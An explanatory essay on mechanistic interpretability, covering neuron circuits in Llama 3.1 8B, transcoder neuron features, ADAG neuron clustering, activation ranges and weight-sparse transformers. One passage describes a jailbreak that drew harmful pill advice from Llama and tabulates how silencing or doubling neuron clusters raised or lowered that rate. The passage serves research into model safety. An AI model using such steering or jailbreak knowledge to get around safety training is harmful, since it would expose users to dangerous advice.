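*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured m, the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a set of neurons C, called a circuit, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and calculated

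faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the whole model and m(∅) is the result with every neuron at its average. If m(M) is 5, m(∅) is 1, and the result with only the circuit working is 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, and should be close to 0. Backup neurons outside the circuit would keep this score high, so it can reveal the redundancy that makes single ablations misleading.

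Nobody could try every set of neurons, so the researchers ranked them by an estimate of their influence:

attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence, and v(x′) is its activation when the subject changes from plural to singular or the reverse. They calculated the derivative with a method called RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation and part of the activation function as fixed at their values for that sentence.

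RelP also corrects for the multiplication inside gated neurons. If a neuron's two weighted sums are 2x and 3x, it outputs 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6, but the estimate, x times the derivative, is 12. This counts the contribution twice, so RelP halves it. The ranking can still miss a neuron that works by changing where the model attends. But the approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, because the researchers scored each circuit on the original model.

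Neurons looked worse than SAE features in most earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the block's outputs, which are coordinates of the residual stream. In this model, one neuron's output spreads over 4,096 coordinates, and each coordinate mixes the outputs of 14,336 neurons. Using the activations inside the block instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP replaced an older method that averaged derivatives at ten points between the two sentences, and this closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

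Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Those 200 make up 0.04 percent of the model's MLP neurons or less, because the researchers counted a neuron once for each token position where it mattered. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

The comparison with SAEs covers only size, however, and 200 neurons may be harder to interpret than 200 features. The benchmark also has only four sentence patterns. A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together, and when the researchers traced connections among 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read.

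### Mixed neurons in a small circuit

A small circuit for one task can include neurons that have more than one meaning across tasks. The film-review neuron responds as r = 6A + 4B − 10AB, where A is 1 if the sentence has a negation and B is 1 if it has an unfavourable adjective; otherwise each is 0. If every sentence in a task has a favourable adjective, B is 0 and the response is 6A. If every adjective is unfavourable, B is 1 and the response is 4 − 4A. The neuron therefore detects negation in the first task and its absence in the second, and each description is correct for its own task.

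A neuron can serve several tasks even when each task uses a small circuit. Suppose a model with 458,752 neurons could do 10,000 tasks, each using 200 neurons. That would make 2 million uses in total, so the average neuron would serve more than four tasks.

In the agreement circuit, one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task well. One in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden". Another in layer 30 is positive on the English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. All three have a plausible connection to grammatical number, but "agrees with the subject" would be a poor general description of the two in layer 30.

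The same study examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the Instruct version of the model. The researchers found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

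A single neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had much less success with single neurons in GPT-2 XL, where changing one never altered the model's behaviour as predicted.

Picking the neurons by hand weakens the case, since 234 of the 257 neurons were left out of the explanation, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand. Some of the chosen neurons fit their labels only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

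### Transcoder features that are neurons

Some of the features that researchers prefer to neurons turn out to be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the directions of transcoder features with those of neurons in 13 open transcoders. They treated a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. When such a neuron is strongly active, its value is close to a product of two weighted sums g and u, and

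g · u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

The product is therefore most positive along the sum of the two weight vectors and most negative along their difference.

Shabalin and Piotrowski called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers, but their share was often close to zero in early layers. In the Gemma 3 family, the late-layer share rose from 57.9 percent in the smallest model to 82.8 percent in the largest. When they trained transcoders from different random weights, in most cases more than half of the features that recurred were neuron features.

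They also compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in the input, using a score that is 1 when the two responses point in the same direction. The neuron features alone scored about 0.3, as high as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. If mixing simply got worse with depth, we would expect neurons to do worst in late layers.

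Near the top of its activation range, a neuron was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature, but over the whole range it was clearly harder to interpret. Neuron features were active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they may leave out many of the contexts that make a neuron look mixed. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases that no neuron matched. The best transcoder feature's top example contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the phrases tested, while the best neuron's top example did so for almost none.

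Using neurons avoids reconstruction error only if an investigator keeps all of them, which is more than a person can read. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, the reduced blocks reconstructed the original output worse than a constant would. They then trained a linear map to correct the error. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but the reconstruction itself was still worse than with transcoders.

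### Describing groups of neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues built ADAG to sort and describe a circuit's neurons without hand-picking them. For each neuron and prompt, it calculates an attribution profile, which lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the most likely next tokens. Both measures include effects that pass through other layers.

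ADAG then compares every pair of neurons in each prompt. If s_in is the cosine similarity of their input profiles and s_out that of their output profiles, with negative values set to 0, the overall similarity is

similarity = 2 · s_in · s_out / (s_in + s_out)

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined similarity of 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions therefore tend to end up in different clusters. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and then clusters the neurons. The investigator chooses the number of clusters, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

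Finally, a language model describes each cluster's average input and output profiles, and ADAG scores the descriptions by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this step on groups that people had already chosen for the Dallas question.

| Average score | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input descriptions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output descriptions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

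The language model had an advantage, since it wrote 20 candidates and the score itself selected the winner.

When ADAG handled the whole task, silencing some of its clusters clearly changed the model's answer. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Silencing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 percent. Silencing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Silencing most of the other clusters made little difference, and many of those had labels about irrelevant places, such as Hilo in Hawaii.

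The second test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent. This one made the Llama model give harmful advice about leftover pills in 28 percent of its responses. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on variants of the prompt, then silenced or doubled each cluster's activations on the original prompt.

| Cluster label | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful when silenced (%) | Harmful when doubled (%) |
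|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12 | 90 |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0 | 52 |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0 | 38 |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56 | 38 |

The first two clusters behaved as their correlations suggest. Silencing the fourth, "medication safety deflection", eliminated harmful advice, although its label and correlation both suggest that this would make harmful advice more common. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" also had the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. ADAG found groups of neurons that affect the model's advice, but someone who relied on the labels to make the model safer could easily have made it less safe.

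An ADAG label describes what a group of neurons does on a particular set of prompts. The "Dallas Texas" neurons may do something else in a recipe or a legal contract, and a different set of prompts could produce different clusters and labels. The labels are enough to investigate one jailbreak, but not to define what each neuron means across all prompts.

### One neuron, several descriptions

An investigator who does want a general description of a mixed neuron could give it several. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assign different concepts to different ranges of activation. If a neuron's activations for a concept have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its range for that concept is

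μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where τ sets the width. Suppose a neuron's activations average 2 for sports and 6 for business, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With τ at 1.5, the ranges are 0.5 to 3.5 and 4.5 to 7.5. Each contains about 87 percent of its concept's activations if these are normally distributed, and an investigator can suppress sports while barely touching business. If the business mean were 3, the sports range would also catch about 69 percent of the business activations.

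Haider and colleagues tested this by erasing concepts from BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. Changing activations only within the target concept's range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with silencing whole neurons, and by up to 14 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In GPT-2, the ranges for different concepts overlapped heavily in early layers, but from about layer 5 or 6 they became easier to separate, which is encouraging for late layers.

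But the "neurons" here are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not elements inside an MLP block, and the concepts are a dataset's own categories, such as four kinds of news. Four categories may each occupy a separate range of one coordinate's activations, but the thousands of topics in ordinary text can't. One coordinate's activations were highest for technology stories with a business angle, such as subscription plans, and in the middle for stories about microchips, which looks more like a gradual scale than a set of separate meanings.

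Activation ranges may also be a poor guide to what a last-layer neuron does. The neuron's direct effect is proportional to its activation, so a higher activation only promotes the same tokens more strongly. Ranges could matter more for neurons in earlier layers, because later neurons with thresholds could respond differently to weak and strong signals.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) allow a neuron or feature to have several descriptions instead of assuming it has one concept. They score the descriptions separately on how well they fit and how well they capture distinct concepts. They report that their descriptions are more accurate than those from existing methods. But when a neuron fires, someone still has to work out which description applies.

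A polysemantic neuron's meaning may depend on which other neurons are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma 3 4B, when translating the Russian word for "red", activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 instead of a single neuron for red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were specific to red. For one of the neurons, the contexts in which such a feature was also active clustered separately from the neuron's unrelated uses. This is one small case, but it suggests describing a neuron by what it means when certain others are active, much as Fusi and colleagues recommend for cells with mixed selectivity in the brain.

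### Training neurons to be readable

All these methods study neurons in models that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

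They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was held at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, counting the places where these parts read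 from and write to the residual stream.

Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The explanation therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is a much harder test for an explanation than predicting activations on more text of the same kind.

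Even these models have mixed neurons. Some parts of the quotation circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines the more ambitious question of whether each weight can be understood over the whole training distribution.

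The circuits may also solve the task differently from the full model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence of this difference. The search for a small circuit is a kind of training, so it could assemble parts that solve the task in a way the full model never uses. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damages its performance, so the parts are necessary, but they may still work differently in the full model. They acknowledge that setting the other parts to their averages is an imperfect test.

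The larger obstacle is that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

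To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to its signal for a single quote and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect, and the existing model had only four layers. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart for a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything would take too much compute.
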